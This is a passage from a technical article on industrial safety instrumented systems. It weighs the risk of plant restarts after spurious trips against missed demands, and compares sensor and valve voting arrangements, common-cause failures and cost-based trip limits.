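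For large losses, startup hours are more dangerous than average, though without a good estimate of t we cannot say by how much. Startups account for 19% of these losses, so the rate ratio for startups is above 1 unless plants spend more than 19% of their time, or about ten weeks a year, starting up. A continuous refinery spends far less than that.

### What newer records add

*Key Information Guidelines for Oil, Gas & Petrochemical Risk Engineering Survey Reports* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2024) reports that the insurers have since extended their analysis to 150 losses over 25 years and have again identified trends by operating mode. The guidelines list the areas that surveyors should concentrate on, including operating procedures and control of maintenance work, but do not give the updated share of losses in each mode.

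Marsh's *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974–2025* is the 29th edition of the list that the "five times" figure comes from. Marsh sorts about 80 of the losses by immediate cause and by the safeguards that failed, but does not say how many happened during startups. The only new entry is a fire at a California refinery in February 2025, which began while workers were preparing equipment for maintenance. The Ras Laffan explosion of June 2026 happened too late to be included.

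European authorities hold many accident reports but use them mainly to draw lessons from individual accidents. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre draws on a database of more than 1,100 chemical accidents reported by EU and OECD countries and selects the cases it considers most instructive. It did the same during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many sites were closing and reopening, in its *Lessons Learned Bulletin on Pandemic Measures and Chemical Process Safety*.

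*Startup/restart or shutdown operations* (2020), from the French accident database ARIA, takes a similar approach. One of its cases is a boiler explosion at a steel plant in 2016, after a long maintenance shutdown. The day and night foremen had repeatedly failed to light the boiler. On the tenth attempt, the night foreman disabled the flame detectors on two burners, and about 90 cubic metres of propane built up before a third burner ignited it. ARIA reports that most of the accidents it studied had organisational causes, such as inadequate procedures or a lack of training. This helps a plant manager decide what to fix, but it does not help estimate s, because every case in the collection is a startup or shutdown.

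The same applies to *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations* (Vaughen, 2020), a review of more than 50 incidents. Vaughen defines transient operation more narrowly than the insurers do, as the time when equipment is moving between a safe idle state and its operating conditions. That definition would be a good basis for a count, but the incidents counted would also have to include accidents during steady running.

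### Two counts that seem to disagree

After Hurricane Katrina shut down many plants on the US Gulf Coast, CSB's *After Katrina* (September 2005) warned them to take care when restarting. Of the 38 significant incidents CSB had investigated since 1998, only 3 (8%) had occurred during the startup of continuous process equipment. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170, but 15 of the deaths were at Texas City. CCPS repeated CSB's numbers in its notice on startup hazards that December.

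If t is 10%, 3 accidents out of 38 give a rate ratio of about 0.8, which would make startups slightly safer than the rest of the time. If t is 2%, the ratio is about 4. The lower t is more plausible here, because the count covers only startups of continuous equipment, whereas the 10% was meant for transient operations of every kind. CSB counted startups of batch processes separately, and did the same for maintenance after a power cut, which fits the accident at Anacortes.

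Three incidents are also too few to estimate the share precisely. Even if the 38 incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 21%. If t is 2%, the rate ratio could then be anywhere from 0.8 to 13. The sample was not random, because the CSB chooses which accidents to investigate.

The other count seems to contradict more directly the claim that stopping and starting are dangerous. *Reckless Operation and Maintenance in the Process Industry* (2022), a conference study of 100 significant incidents in seven industries, places 75% of them in routine operation and 22% in maintenance. These categories are phases in the life of a plant, alongside commissioning and decommissioning. A restart after a trip belongs to the operating phase, so the 75% may include some restarts. The study also reports that the vast majority of the maintenance incidents took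 place during shutdown and startup. If all 22 maintenance incidents did, and none of the 75 operating incidents did, the rate ratio at a t of 10% would be about 2.5.

The study's incidents killed 3,363 people, or about 34 each on average, so it is a collection of extreme cases, like the insurers' lists, but by a different measure. Its findings and those of Jarvis and Goddard can both be right. Jarvis and Goddard found many accidents in transient operation partly because they classified accidents by what the plant was doing at the time, while the conference study classified them by the phase of its life the plant had reached.

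### How much depends on the hours

The table below applies the rate ratio to the main counts, with three assumed values of t.

| Count | Share of accidents | t = 2% | t = 5% | t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duguid: everything except normal operation | 45% | 40 | 16 | 7 |
| Jarvis and Goddard: all transient operation | 47% | 43 | 17 | 8 |
| Jarvis and Goddard: startups, trips and utility failures | 27% | 18 | 7 | 3 |
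| Jarvis and Goddard: startups only | 19% | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| CSB: startups of continuous equipment | 8% | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

A broad definition of transient operation covers more hours as well as more accidents, so the right-hand columns suit the upper rows and the left-hand columns suit the lower ones. A unit that starts up twice a year, taking three days each time, spends 1.6% of its time starting up, and the insurers' 19% then gives a rate ratio of about 14. If each startup takes nine days, the ratio is about 4.5. "Five times" and "ten times" are both believable as orders of magnitude, but we cannot tell from the evidence which is closer.

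The comparison also depends on what transient operation is compared with. The formula counts maintenance as non-transient time, although maintenance is dangerous too. If plants spent 10% of their time in transient operation, 5% in maintenance and 85% in normal running, the insurers' losses would imply that an hour of transient operation is 8 times as dangerous as an average hour of everything else, but about 11 times as dangerous as an hour of normal running.

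Someone designing a trip needs to know the risk of one restart. A three-day restart is as dangerous as 30 days of ordinary running if the hourly risk is ten times the usual level, but only 6 days if it is twice the usual level. This uncertainty is perhaps tolerable for a SIF that trips spuriously once in ten years. On a site with five spurious trips a year, however, the restarts take 15 days in total and could be as dangerous as either 30 or 150 days of ordinary running, depending on which multiple is right.

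Old ratios may also not apply to modern plants. Ostrowski and Keim point out that more reliable equipment and longer intervals between turnarounds leave operators less familiar with startups, and Clarke notes that an operator may now work for years without seeing one. If plants restart less often while the share of accidents in restarts stays the same, each restart has become more dangerous. Reducing spurious trips would then prevent some accidents but also give operators less practice for the remaining restarts.

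### Which accidents and which restarts

The insurance figures all cover accidents selected by cost. Marsh ranks them by property damage and ignores deaths, injuries and lost production. Jasper Clark, writing for Marsh about the 2024 edition, gave the threshold for entry as US$240 million. A fire that kills six people around a coke drum may cause less damage than that. Jarvis and Goddard acknowledge that their own selection may miss fatal accidents and warn readers not to treat it as a detailed statistical analysis. Restarts bring people close to the equipment, so a count by deaths might well give startups a larger share than a count by damage.

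Definitions vary just as much. Clarke illustrates the hazards of transient operation with two accidents that did not follow a trip. At Formosa Plastics in Illinois in 2004, an operator cleaning one of 24 reactors apparently overrode an interlock and opened the wrong one. The escaping gas exploded and killed five people. Cleaning was a normal step in every batch. At Williams Geismar in Louisiana in 2013, workers were switching a running distillation column to a standby heater. Propane had collected in the heater during the 16 months it stood idle, and valves isolated the heater from any pressure relief. When hot water began to flow, the liquid propane expanded and burst the shell within about three minutes, killing two people. Both accidents are good reasons to study unusual operations, but neither shows that a spurious trip is dangerous.

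None of the counts separates restarts after spurious trips from restarts after turnarounds, and the two may carry quite different risks. After a turnaround, the plant is cold and workers have opened and modified much of its equipment, so there are more chances of a reassembly error, but the staff have had weeks to prepare. A spurious trip leaves the equipment closed and mostly unchanged, but it can happen in the middle of the night, with hot material in the pipes and only the normal crew on site. CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* makes a similar distinction, dealing separately with startups after normal, unscheduled and emergency shutdowns.

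Among the insurers' 100 losses, spurious trips could have played a part in the two equipment trips and in any of the 19 startups, since Jarvis and Goddard do not say what had stopped the plant beforehand. The number of large losses that began with a spurious trip is therefore between 0 and 21. It could be 0 even if restarts are as dangerous as Amoco believed, because all 19 startups may have followed turnarounds or real emergencies.

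Insurers may already have much of the information needed to narrow this range. In their 2024 guidelines, Jarvis and Goddard ask surveyors to report the number of unplanned shutdowns at each site in each month of the past year, with the direct and root causes of each shutdown. If insurers pooled those reports and marked which shutdowns were spurious, they could calculate the risk of a restart after a spurious trip by dividing the number of subsequent accidents by the number of restarts. They would not need to know how many hours plants spend starting up.

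## Choosing how many sensors must agree before the plant stops

A plant with fewer spurious trips needs fewer restarts. In the overfilling example, the trip depends on a single level transmitter, so one false reading above 90% shuts the feed valve. The designers could install two or three transmitters and decide how many must read above 90% before the logic solver acts. Engineers call this rule voting and write it as MooN, meaning the plant trips when at least M of N channels reach the trip limit. A channel here is one transmitter with its wiring.

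### Four common arrangements

Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide for designers, compares each channel to a switch in a circuit whose current keeps the plant running. With a single switch, an arrangement called 1oo1, the plant trips whenever the switch opens, even if it opens in error. Kenexis recommends this arrangement wherever it meets the plant's targets, because it is the cheapest and easiest to maintain.

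In a 1oo2 arrangement, the current passes through two switches in series, and either can stop it. If the contacts of one switch weld together, which is a dangerous failure, the other can still trip the plant. But the plant also trips if either switch opens falsely.

A two-out-of-two (2oo2) arrangement wires the two switches in parallel, so current flows until both open. This prevents a single false opening from stopping the plant, but it also means that the switches can't trip the plant if either one welds shut.

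A 2oo3 system trips the plant when any two of its three switches open. Each switch has two contacts, and the circuit connects three parallel pairs of contacts in series: A with B, A with C, and B with C. When two switches open, the pair containing both of them stops the current. The other two switches can still trip the plant if one welds shut, or keep it running if one opens by mistake.

Lundteigen and Rausand show that a MooN arrangement tolerates N − M dangerous failures and M − 1 spurious ones, so a 2oo4 arrangement tolerates two dangerous failures but only one spurious one. The two numbers are easy to confuse. Ye found that this confusion led to a wrong spurious trip formula for 2oo4 in a 2002 technical report from ISA, the American instrumentation society. The oil company Saudi Aramco took its own formulas from that report.

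### From failure rates to missed demands

Suppose each transmitter has D = 2 hidden dangerous failures per million hours, or about one in 57 years, and technicians test all the transmitters together once a year, so T = 8,760 hours. These transmitters are less reliable than the complete level function assumed earlier, which makes the effect of adding more easier to see.

As before, the chance that a given transmitter has failed by time t after the test is about Dt, so the average for 1oo1 is DT/2.

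A 1oo2 pair misses a demand only if both transmitters have failed. The chance of that is (Dt)², which averages (DT)²/3 over the interval. Multiplying the two average PFDs would give (DT)²/4, which is too low. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that because the transmitters are tested at the same time, both are most likely to have failed shortly before the next test.

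A 2oo2 pair misses a demand if either transmitter has failed. The chance of this is about 2Dt, which averages DT. With 2oo3, any two failures disable the trip, and three pairs can fail, so the chance is 3(Dt)² and the average is (DT)².

The formulas so far assume that the transmitters fail independently. In practice, a technician may miscalibrate all of them, or the same deposit may plug all their connections to the vessel. The common-cause fraction b, also called beta, is the share of a channel's failures that affect all redundant channels together. Against these failures, two or three transmitters are no better than one with a failure rate of bD, so the PFD of 1oo2 and 2oo3 rises by bDT/2. The 2oo2 formula needs no such term because a single failure already disables that arrangement.

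Strictly, the independent part should use the rate (1 − b)D, because the fraction b is already counted in the common-cause part. With b = 5%, this correction lowers the PFD of the 1oo2 pair by only 2%, and the simplified formulas omit it.

### From failure rates to spurious trips

Suppose each transmitter also gives a false high reading S = 5 times per million hours, or about once in 23 years, and technicians take an average of R = 24 hours to notice and repair the fault.

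A single transmitter causes spurious trips at a rate S. With two transmitters in a 1oo2 arrangement, where either one can trip the plant, the rate is (2 − b)S, where b is the fraction of each transmitter's spurious trips that come from a cause affecting both. The rate is less than 2S because a shared cause trips the plant only once.

With 2oo2, a false reading from one transmitter trips the plant only if the other also fails before technicians finish the repair. Either transmitter can fail first, so first failures occur at a rate of 2S. The chance that the other follows within R hours is SR, so the spurious trip rate is 2S²R. With 2oo3, first failures occur at a rate of 3S and either of the two remaining transmitters can follow, so the spurious trip rate is 3S × 2SR = 6S²R. Common-cause failures add bS in both cases.

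| Arrangement | PFD | STR per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | DT/2 | S |
| 1oo2 | (DT)²/3 + bDT/2 | (2 − b)S |
| 2oo2 | DT | 2S²R + bS |
| 2oo3 | (DT)² + bDT/2 | 6S²R + bS |

With b = 5% for both kinds of failure, the example gives these results:

| Arrangement | PFD | Missed demands | SIL band | STR per year | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.0088 | 1 in 114 | 2 | 0.044 | 23 years |
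| 1oo2 | 0.00054 | 1 in 1,850 | 3 | 0.085 | 12 years |
| 2oo2 | 0.0175 | 1 in 57 | 1 | 0.0022 | 450 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.00075 | 1 in 1,340 | 3 | 0.0022 | 450 years |

Replacing one transmitter with a 1oo2 pair makes missed demands 16 times rarer but almost doubles the number of spurious trips. A 2oo2 pair makes spurious trips 20 times rarer but doubles the number of missed demands. The number of extra trips worth accepting for added safety depends on the cost and risks of a trip at the particular plant.

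A 2oo3 group reduces missed demands by a factor of 12 and spurious trips by a factor of 20, but the plant has to connect, calibrate and test a third transmitter. PTQ (2024), a refining magazine, notes that 2oo3 does not improve on 1oo2 for PFD or on 2oo2 for spurious trips. In this example it comes close to both. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* (2021), a conference paper, reports that many plants have moved from one or two sensors to 2oo3 to reduce spurious trips.

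### Why a low PFD is not enough for a SIL

The SIL bands in the table apply to the transmitters alone. The logic solver and the valve add their own PFDs, so the complete function may fall into a lower band.

According to a poster from the instrument maker PR electronics, IEC 61511 requires no spare channels at SIL 1 or SIL 2 for functions with infrequent demands, but these functions must tolerate one dangerous failure at SIL 3 and two at SIL 4. Testing a single transmitter every month instead of every year would lower its PFD to 0.0007, inside the SIL 3 band, but without a spare channel it would still qualify for only SIL 2. Both 1oo2 and 2oo3 tolerate one dangerous failure and can qualify for SIL 3.

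IEC 61508 offers another route that uses the share of failures that are safe or detected. For the transmitters in the example, with no detected dangerous failures, this share is 5/(5 + 2) = 71%. With one spare channel, a device with a microprocessor qualifies for at most SIL 2 if its share is between 60% and 90%, and for SIL 3 only if its share is at least 90%.

If the transmitters produced 18 false readings per million hours instead of 5, the share would rise to 90% and the pair could be rated SIL 3, even though it would cause more than three times as many spurious trips and miss just as many demands. Rausand and Lundteigen (2017), in *Solutions for problems*, the answers to exercises for a textbook on safety systems, note that the rule may force designers to choose a valve that is more likely to fail towards its safe state. They recommend looking for low rates of both safe and dangerous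 failures.

### The limit set by common causes

Common-cause failures contribute 0.00044 to the PFD in the example, which is 81% of the total for the 1oo2 pair and 59% for the 2oo3 group. They matter even more for spurious trips. Two independent false readings would trip the 2oo3 group about once in 32,000 years, but a common cause would trip it about once in 460 years. Adding a fourth transmitter to make a 2oo4 group would lower the PFD from 0.00075 to 0.00044 and leave the spurious trip rate almost unchanged. Adding more than four would bring almost no further benefit.

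A comparison that leaves out common causes can therefore be very misleading. Kenexis gives a 2oo3 group a spurious trip rate of 8.7 per billion hours, against 4.5 per million hours for a single device. These figures match the formula above with a repair time of 72 hours and b = 0. With b = 5%, the rate for the same group would be 27 times as high. Kenexis also puts the rate for 2oo3 at three times that for 2oo2, but the two are nearly equal when common causes are included.

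Field data suggest that 5% is too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Of 112 hidden dangerous failures in process transmitters, 32 belonged to events in which several devices of the same type failed from the same cause within a limited time. Hauge and colleagues suggest a b of 15% for transmitters and 12% for shutdown valves, up from 6% and 5% in an earlier data handbook. The installations varied widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment.

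With b = 15%, the PFD in the example rises to 0.0014 for the 1oo2 pair and 0.0016 for the 2oo3 group. Both drop from the SIL 3 band to SIL 2, although no transmitter is less reliable than before. A designer who relies on the 5% figure could therefore believe a function is much safer than it is.

We cannot assume the same 15% for spurious trips, because Hauge and colleagues counted hidden dangerous failures. The two kinds of failure often have different causes. Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of a valve, which may stick open because of corrosion or debris but close when it shouldn't because hydraulic fluid has leaked from its actuator. Lundteigen and Rausand add that the checklist in IEC 61508 for estimating b may not suit spurious failures. If b were 15% for those too, the 2oo3 group would trip spuriously once in about 150 years instead of 450.

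Testing the transmitters at different times also helps. NTNU calculates that testing the second transmitter of a 1oo2 pair halfway between tests of the first lowers the independent part of the PFD by 38%. In the example, this reduction has little effect on the total PFD because the independent part is small. But a test of either transmitter would also uncover a common-cause failure, and repairing that transmitter would restore the trip. Staggering the tests would therefore halve the average duration of such a failure and lower the total PFD from 0.00054 to about 0.00028.

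Common-cause failures are more serious when the transmitters that trip the plant also control the level. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* describes plants that use the middle reading of three sensors for control, some of which also use the same three for a 2oo3 trip. If one transmitter sticks, the middle reading is still usable and the trip still works. But if a common cause makes all three stick, the vessel is as exposed as it would be with a single shared transmitter.

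With separate control and a demand once in ten years, the 2oo3 transmitters would let the vessel overflow about once in 13,000 years. A common-cause failure of the shared transmitters would occur about once in 1,100 years. If each of these failures let the level rise unnoticed, overflows would be over ten times as frequent as the rate calculated from the PFD. The PFD formula is valid only when something other than the transmitters causes the demands.

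### Why published spurious trip rates differ

The IEC standards give no formula for the spurious trip rate, so engineers use several, which give different results. The next table applies six of them to the example, counting only false readings. The ISA formula comes from Lundteigen and Rausand's comparison.

| Method | 1oo2, trips per year | 2oo3, trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lundteigen and Rausand | 0.085 | 0.0022 |
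| Ye | 0.088 | 0.0022 |
| ISA | 0.090 | 0.0022 |
| PDS | 0.088 | 0.0044 |
| PTQ | 0.088 | 0.0052 |
| Kenexis, with a 72-hour repair | 0.088 | 0.00009 |

The formulas for 1oo2 differ too little to matter. Lundteigen and Rausand use (2 − b)S in their comparison, Ye uses 2S, and ISA uses (2 + b)S, which adds the common-cause failures to the full rates of both channels. Common causes reduce spurious trips in the first formula, which makes sense because one cause that strikes both channels produces one trip instead of two. Elsewhere, Lundteigen and Rausand call this effect "slightly odd" in a similar formula.

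The highest rate for 2oo3 is more than 50 times the lowest, mostly because of different assumptions about common causes and repair time. Kenexis and PTQ both leave out common causes. PTQ, which warns readers not to use its formulas for real calculations, also in effect assumes that a failed transmitter stays in place until the next yearly test, so a second false reading has months to occur instead of one day. That assumption would fit a plant where the logic solver gives no alarm when one transmitter disagrees with the other two. For such a plant, the 2oo3 rate in the example would be about 0.007 per year once common causes are added, three times the rate with a one-day repair.

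PDS, a method from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, treats common causes differently. Its name is a Norwegian abbreviation for the reliability of computer-based safety systems. The simple model assumes that a common cause always affects every channel. PDS defines b for a pair and corrects it for larger groups, since a cause that affects two transmitters may not affect the third. Two failures are enough to trip a 2oo3 group, and three different pairs can fail, so PDS multiplies b by 2.0. The same correction applies to missed demands and would raise the PFD of the 2oo3 group to 0.0012, just outside the SIL 3 band.

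This correction is more realistic where a cause, such as a deposit in the pipework, might affect only some of the transmitters. The simple model suits a fault that always affects all three. Ye shows that the two methods otherwise agree closely, because independent false readings rarely coincide.

Methods also differ in which failures they count. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), a handbook for PDS, defines a failure as "safe" only if it could cause a spurious trip. A minor actuator leak that affects neither the trip nor production goes in a separate, non-critical category. The handbook quotes an older IEC 61508 definition that could count such leaks as safe failures. Using a failure rate based on that definition in a spurious trip formula would predict too many trips. PDS also excludes false signals that self-tests or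 operators catch in time.

The largest disagreement is over dangerous failures that the self-tests detect. Suppose the self-tests find 6 dangerous failures per million hours in each transmitter, a rate that Rausand and Lundteigen use in an exercise. If every such failure trips the plant, a single transmitter's spurious trip rate rises from 0.044 to 0.096 per year. For a 1oo2 pair, Ye's formula gives 0.19 per year, because a detected fault in either channel trips the plant. Lundteigen and Rausand get 0.088, because in their calculation the plant trips only after detected faults have disabled both channels.

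Each formula is right for a logic solver that matches its assumptions. More recent work has not produced a single accepted set. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) found weaknesses in the existing formulas and proposed new ones. Qi, Kan and colleagues proposed another set in *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* (2020). Before using any of these formulas, an engineer has to find out how the plant's logic solver responds to a detected fault.

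### When the system finds a fault in itself

A logic solver can recognise a broken wire from its out-of-range signal, and it can also compare the transmitters with each other. If two read 60% and one reads 75%, the one reading 75% is probably wrong. With only two transmitters, the comparison shows that they disagree but not which one is wrong.

Designers have to choose between a trip and an alarm. With several transmitters, they can also change the voting while the alarm is on, so that the plant keeps running until technicians make the repair.

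In a 2oo3 group, the logic solver can count a faulty transmitter as a vote to trip. One more vote is then enough to trip the plant, so the other two transmitters work as a 1oo2 pair. If the solver counts the faulty transmitter as a vote against tripping, both of the others must agree, so they work as a 2oo2 pair. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a textbook extract, shows that the same thing happens without any change to the program: a channel that fails open leaves a 1oo2 arrangement, and one that fails shorted leaves 2oo2.

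In the example, running the transmitters as a 1oo2 pair for 24 hours gives about a 1 in 4,300 chance of a spurious trip, rising to about 1 in 140 if a spare part takes a month to arrive. Running them as a 2oo2 pair almost removes that risk, but they would miss about 1 demand in 57 instead of 1 in 1,340. Either choice may be acceptable for a one-day repair, but for a longer one the designers need to set a time limit, after which the plant has to stop or operators have to provide other protection.

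If one transmitter in a 1oo2 pair is faulty, the plant stops at once if the logic solver counts the fault as a vote to trip, but keeps running on the other transmitter if the solver ignores the faulty one. Moore Industries, an instrument maker, describes the second response, in which 1oo2 becomes 1oo1 and an alarm stays on until the repair, normally within 72 hours. Some systems use 1oo2D, which adds a separate diagnostic switch that can also bring the plant to a safe state, according to the safety consultancy exida. 1oo2D tends to lower the PFD but depends heavily on good diagnostics.

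*Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) found that the standard's formulas for the hourly rate of dangerous failures assume that the system brings the plant to a safe state when it detects such a failure. A designer who uses those formulas but programs the system only to raise an alarm will underestimate the danger.

Even with 2oo3 voting, one failure can stop the plant. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine protected by three controllers. Over about ten minutes, one controller stopped finishing its calculations on time, fell out of step with the other two and lost contact with the modules that handle the signals. The system classified this as a dangerous detected failure. The controller then disabled its outputs, as the manufacturer intended, which forced all the safety channels to their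 safe values. Signals for fire, gas and the emergency push buttons appeared at the same moment, and the turbine tripped, although process data showed no emergency.

This trip was spurious because there was no demand, although the system followed its design and the case study concludes that it was an intended protective action. Somebody still had to restart the turbine. The three controllers tolerated many single faults, but for this one they behaved like a 1oo3 arrangement, in which any controller can stop the plant by itself. An STR calculation that assumed 2oo3 voting would have left out this kind of trip. Designers can avoid the same mistake by checking, for each fault the system can detect, which outputs change and whether the others can still outvote them.

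### Why the valves often matter more

Valves move, corrode and collect dirt, and they tend to fail more often than transmitters. In the field data from Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 1,120 shutdown valves had 279 hidden dangerous failures and 1,746 process transmitters had 112. If the observation periods were similar, a valve was almost four times as likely as a transmitter to have such a failure.

Valves can also cause most spurious trips. Rausand and Lundteigen work through a function with four pressure transmitters in a 2oo4 arrangement, one logic solver and two shutdown valves in a 1oo2 arrangement. The function trips spuriously 2.68 times per 100,000 hours, or about once in four years, and the valves cause 2.03 of those trips. The logic solver causes most of the rest, almost entirely because its detected dangerous failures trip the plant. The transmitters cause about 1% of the total.

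The level function shows how this affects the choice of voting. The table below uses the transmitters from the example, with failure rates for the valves and logic solver taken from Rausand and Lundteigen's exercises. Each valve, together with its solenoid valve, has 12 hidden dangerous failures and 10 false closures per million hours. The table assumes that tests are yearly, b is 5% throughout, and detected faults only raise an alarm.

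| Transmitters | Valves | PFD | SIL band | STR per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | One | 0.062 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 2oo3 | One | 0.054 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1oo1 | Two, 1oo2 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 1oo2 | Two, 1oo2 | 0.0073 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 2oo3 | Two, 1oo2 | 0.0075 | 2 | 0.17 |

With one valve, two extra transmitters reduce spurious trips by about a third but lower the PFD by only 13%, because most missed demands come from the valve. A second valve improves safety far more but adds about one spurious trip every 12 years. With two valves, a 2oo3 group of transmitters gives nearly the same PFD as a 1oo2 pair and about a third fewer spurious trips.

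Rausand and Lundteigen rule out extending 2oo3 voting to the valves because of the cost of installation and maintenance, the added complexity and sometimes the weight. Much of the cost comes from the pipe layout. Each switch in a 2oo3 circuit has two contacts, but a valve has only one opening for the flow, so building the same layout with pipes would take six valves. They also reject a 2oo2 pair, with two valves on parallel branches, because it would probably miss the SIL target. This arrangement would prevent most spurious closures, but both valves would have to close to stop the flow.

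A cheaper way to lower the PFD is to test the existing valve more often. In a partial stroke test, the valve closes partway and reopens while the plant keeps running. This can reveal a stuck valve, but not one that would leak when shut. In one of Rausand and Lundteigen's exercises, the test finds 48% of hidden dangerous failures. Adding roughly monthly partial tests to the yearly full test lowers the valve's own PFD from 0.035 to 0.020, without adding a second valve that could close by mistake.

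## Deciding how many spurious trips to accept

With three transmitters and two valves, the level function trips spuriously about once in six years. Under IEC 61511, whoever writes the specification decides whether that is too often. Commercial methods for deciding this start from the cost of a stop and leave out the chance that the stop or the restart will cause an accident.

### Limits based on cost

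Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a guide to a tool in the company's plant-management software, explains how to decide whether extra equipment is worth buying. In its example, a single pressure sensor causes 0.01 spurious trips a year. Each trip stops production for 4 hours at $100,000 an hour, so spurious trips cost an average of $4,000 a year. Adding a second sensor in a 2oo2 arrangement would leave almost only trips from common causes. If the common-cause fraction is 4%, these would occur 0.0004 times a year and cost $160. The guide mistakenly gives 0.004 times a year and $1,600, which makes the annual saving $2,400 instead of $3,840.

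The tool then deducts yearly testing, repairs and depreciation over ten years, and treats the purchase as justified if the return on capital exceeds 15%. If testing and repairs are left out, the saving would justify spending about $15,000 on the second sensor. The saving depends heavily on how long the plant is down. If the unit lost three days of production instead of four hours, each trip would cost $7.2 million and the second sensor would save about $69,000 a year.

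The extra equipment also affects missed demands, so Cenosco tells designers to check separately that the PFD still meets its target. The spurious trip calculation rarely includes safety, because a spurious trip is assumed to put the process into a safe state. Like the IEC 61508 definition of a safe failure, the calculation does not cover what happens after the plant has stopped.

A company can also set a fixed rule for all its functions. Risknowlogy's *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* describes a commercial scale for this, on which a more expensive trip requires a higher level, meaning a lower chance of a spurious trip. Each company sets its own cost bands based on its finances, its insurance and the cost of a shutdown and startup. The table below uses Risknowlogy's example bands, with its probabilities interpreted as the chance of a spurious trip in a year. The last column is the highest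 cost in each band multiplied by the highest chance.

| Spurious trip level | Cost of one trip | Highest chance per year | Highest average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100,000 to €500,000 | 1 in 10 | €50,000 |
| 2 | €500,000 to €1 million | 1 in 100 | €10,000 |
| 3 | €1 million to €5 million | 1 in 1,000 | €5,000 |
| 4 | €5 million to €10 million | 1 in 10,000 | €1,000 |
| 5 | €10 million to €20 million | 1 in 100,000 | €200 |
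| 6 | €20 million to €50 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | €50 |

These bands are extremely strict for expensive trips. Moving a function whose trips cost €50 million from level 5 to level 6 would save at most €500 a year, which would justify only about €2,000 of equipment under the 15% rule. The upper levels may also be unachievable. In the voting example, common causes limit the 2oo3 transmitters to level 2, even before the designer adds a valve.

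Risknowlogy calls startup and shutdown the two most dangerous modes of a plant and recommends keeping them to an absolute minimum, but its spurious trip levels depend only on money. Ye's reasons for limiting the spurious trip rate include human error during the restart as well as lost production.

### Comparing designs on several measures

A designer can keep the measures separate instead of reducing them all to cost. *Modelling and Optimization of Safety Instrumented Systems* (Torres-Echeverria, 2009) treats PFD, STR and lifecycle cost as three objectives and uses a genetic algorithm to search for good designs. The program starts with a set of possible designs and calculates all three measures for each. It then combines the better designs, makes random changes and repeats the process. The aim is to find designs that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. The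 designs can differ in the number and type of devices, the voting, and the frequency and order of tests. The thesis also accounts for spurious trips that the tests cause.

The voting example shows the result on a small scale. A 2oo3 group has a lower PFD and a lower STR than a single transmitter, so the single transmitter is eliminated when those are the only two measures. The 1oo2 pair stays because it has the lowest PFD. The 2oo2 pair stays only because its STR is about 1% lower than the 2oo3 group's, even though its PFD is more than 20 times as high. If the designer adds cost as a third measure, the single transmitter returns because it is the cheapest. All four arrangements then remain, and the designer still has to choose among them.

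To decide how many spurious trips to accept, the designer needs to know how many missed demands would be worth accepting to avoid one spurious trip. The cost model in Torres-Echeverria's thesis includes accidents and production lost to spurious trips, but it would need a separate term for accidents during a restart.

### Adding the two risks together

Let d be the number of demands a year, and p the chance that one stop and restart ends in an accident as severe as the one the trip is meant to prevent. The expected number of severe accidents a year is then

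total risk = d × PFD + STR × p.

The first term covers the demands that the SIF fails to act on, and the second covers the stops it causes when there is no demand. Stops after real demands also lead to restarts, but their number is almost the same for every design, so they hardly affect a comparison.

With the transmitters from the voting example and one demand in ten years, the 1oo2 pair has a total risk of 0.1 × 0.00054 + 0.0854p, and the 2oo3 group has 0.1 × 0.000745 + 0.0022p. The 2oo3 group misses slightly more demands, which adds 0.0000205 accidents a year, but it avoids 0.0832 spurious trips a year. The two designs are equally safe when 0.0832p = 0.0000205, which gives p = 0.00025, or about 1 in 4,000. If restarts are more dangerous than that, the 2oo3 group is safer.

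By the same calculation, a 2oo2 pair adds 0.1 × 0.0088 = 0.00088 accidents a year from missed demands and avoids 0.0416 spurious trips a year compared with a single transmitter. The pair is safer than the single transmitter only if p is above 0.021, or about 1 in 50. Even then a 2oo3 group would be better still, so a 2oo2 pair makes sense only where a third transmitter is impossible or too expensive.

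The break-even value of p is d times the difference in PFD divided by the difference in STR, so it is proportional to the demand rate. The table below gives rounded values. Its last row uses the valve failure rates from the level function.

| Change in design | Safer if p is | One demand a year | One in 10 years | One in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 transmitters to 2oo3 | above | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
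| 1oo1 transmitter to 2oo2 | above | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |
| 1oo1 transmitter to 1oo2 | below | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |
| One valve to two, 1oo2 | below | 1 in 2 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 180 |

When demands are rare, the SIF has few chances to prevent an accident, but it can trip spuriously at any time. If p is 1 in 10,000, the 2oo3 group is safer than the 1oo2 pair when demands come once in 100 years, but less safe when they come once a year.

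The thresholds also depend on the reliability model. At one demand in ten years, the PDS correction for common causes moves the threshold between 1oo2 and 2oo3 from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 1,300.

Because p refers to an accident of a particular severity, the same restart can have a different p for each SIF. If a restart has a 1 in 400 chance of causing a fire that would do a tenth of the harm the SIF prevents, the designer can use 1 in 4,000 for p. For a SIF that guards only against a minor spill, p would be higher because more restart accidents would be at least as bad.

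### How large the chance might be

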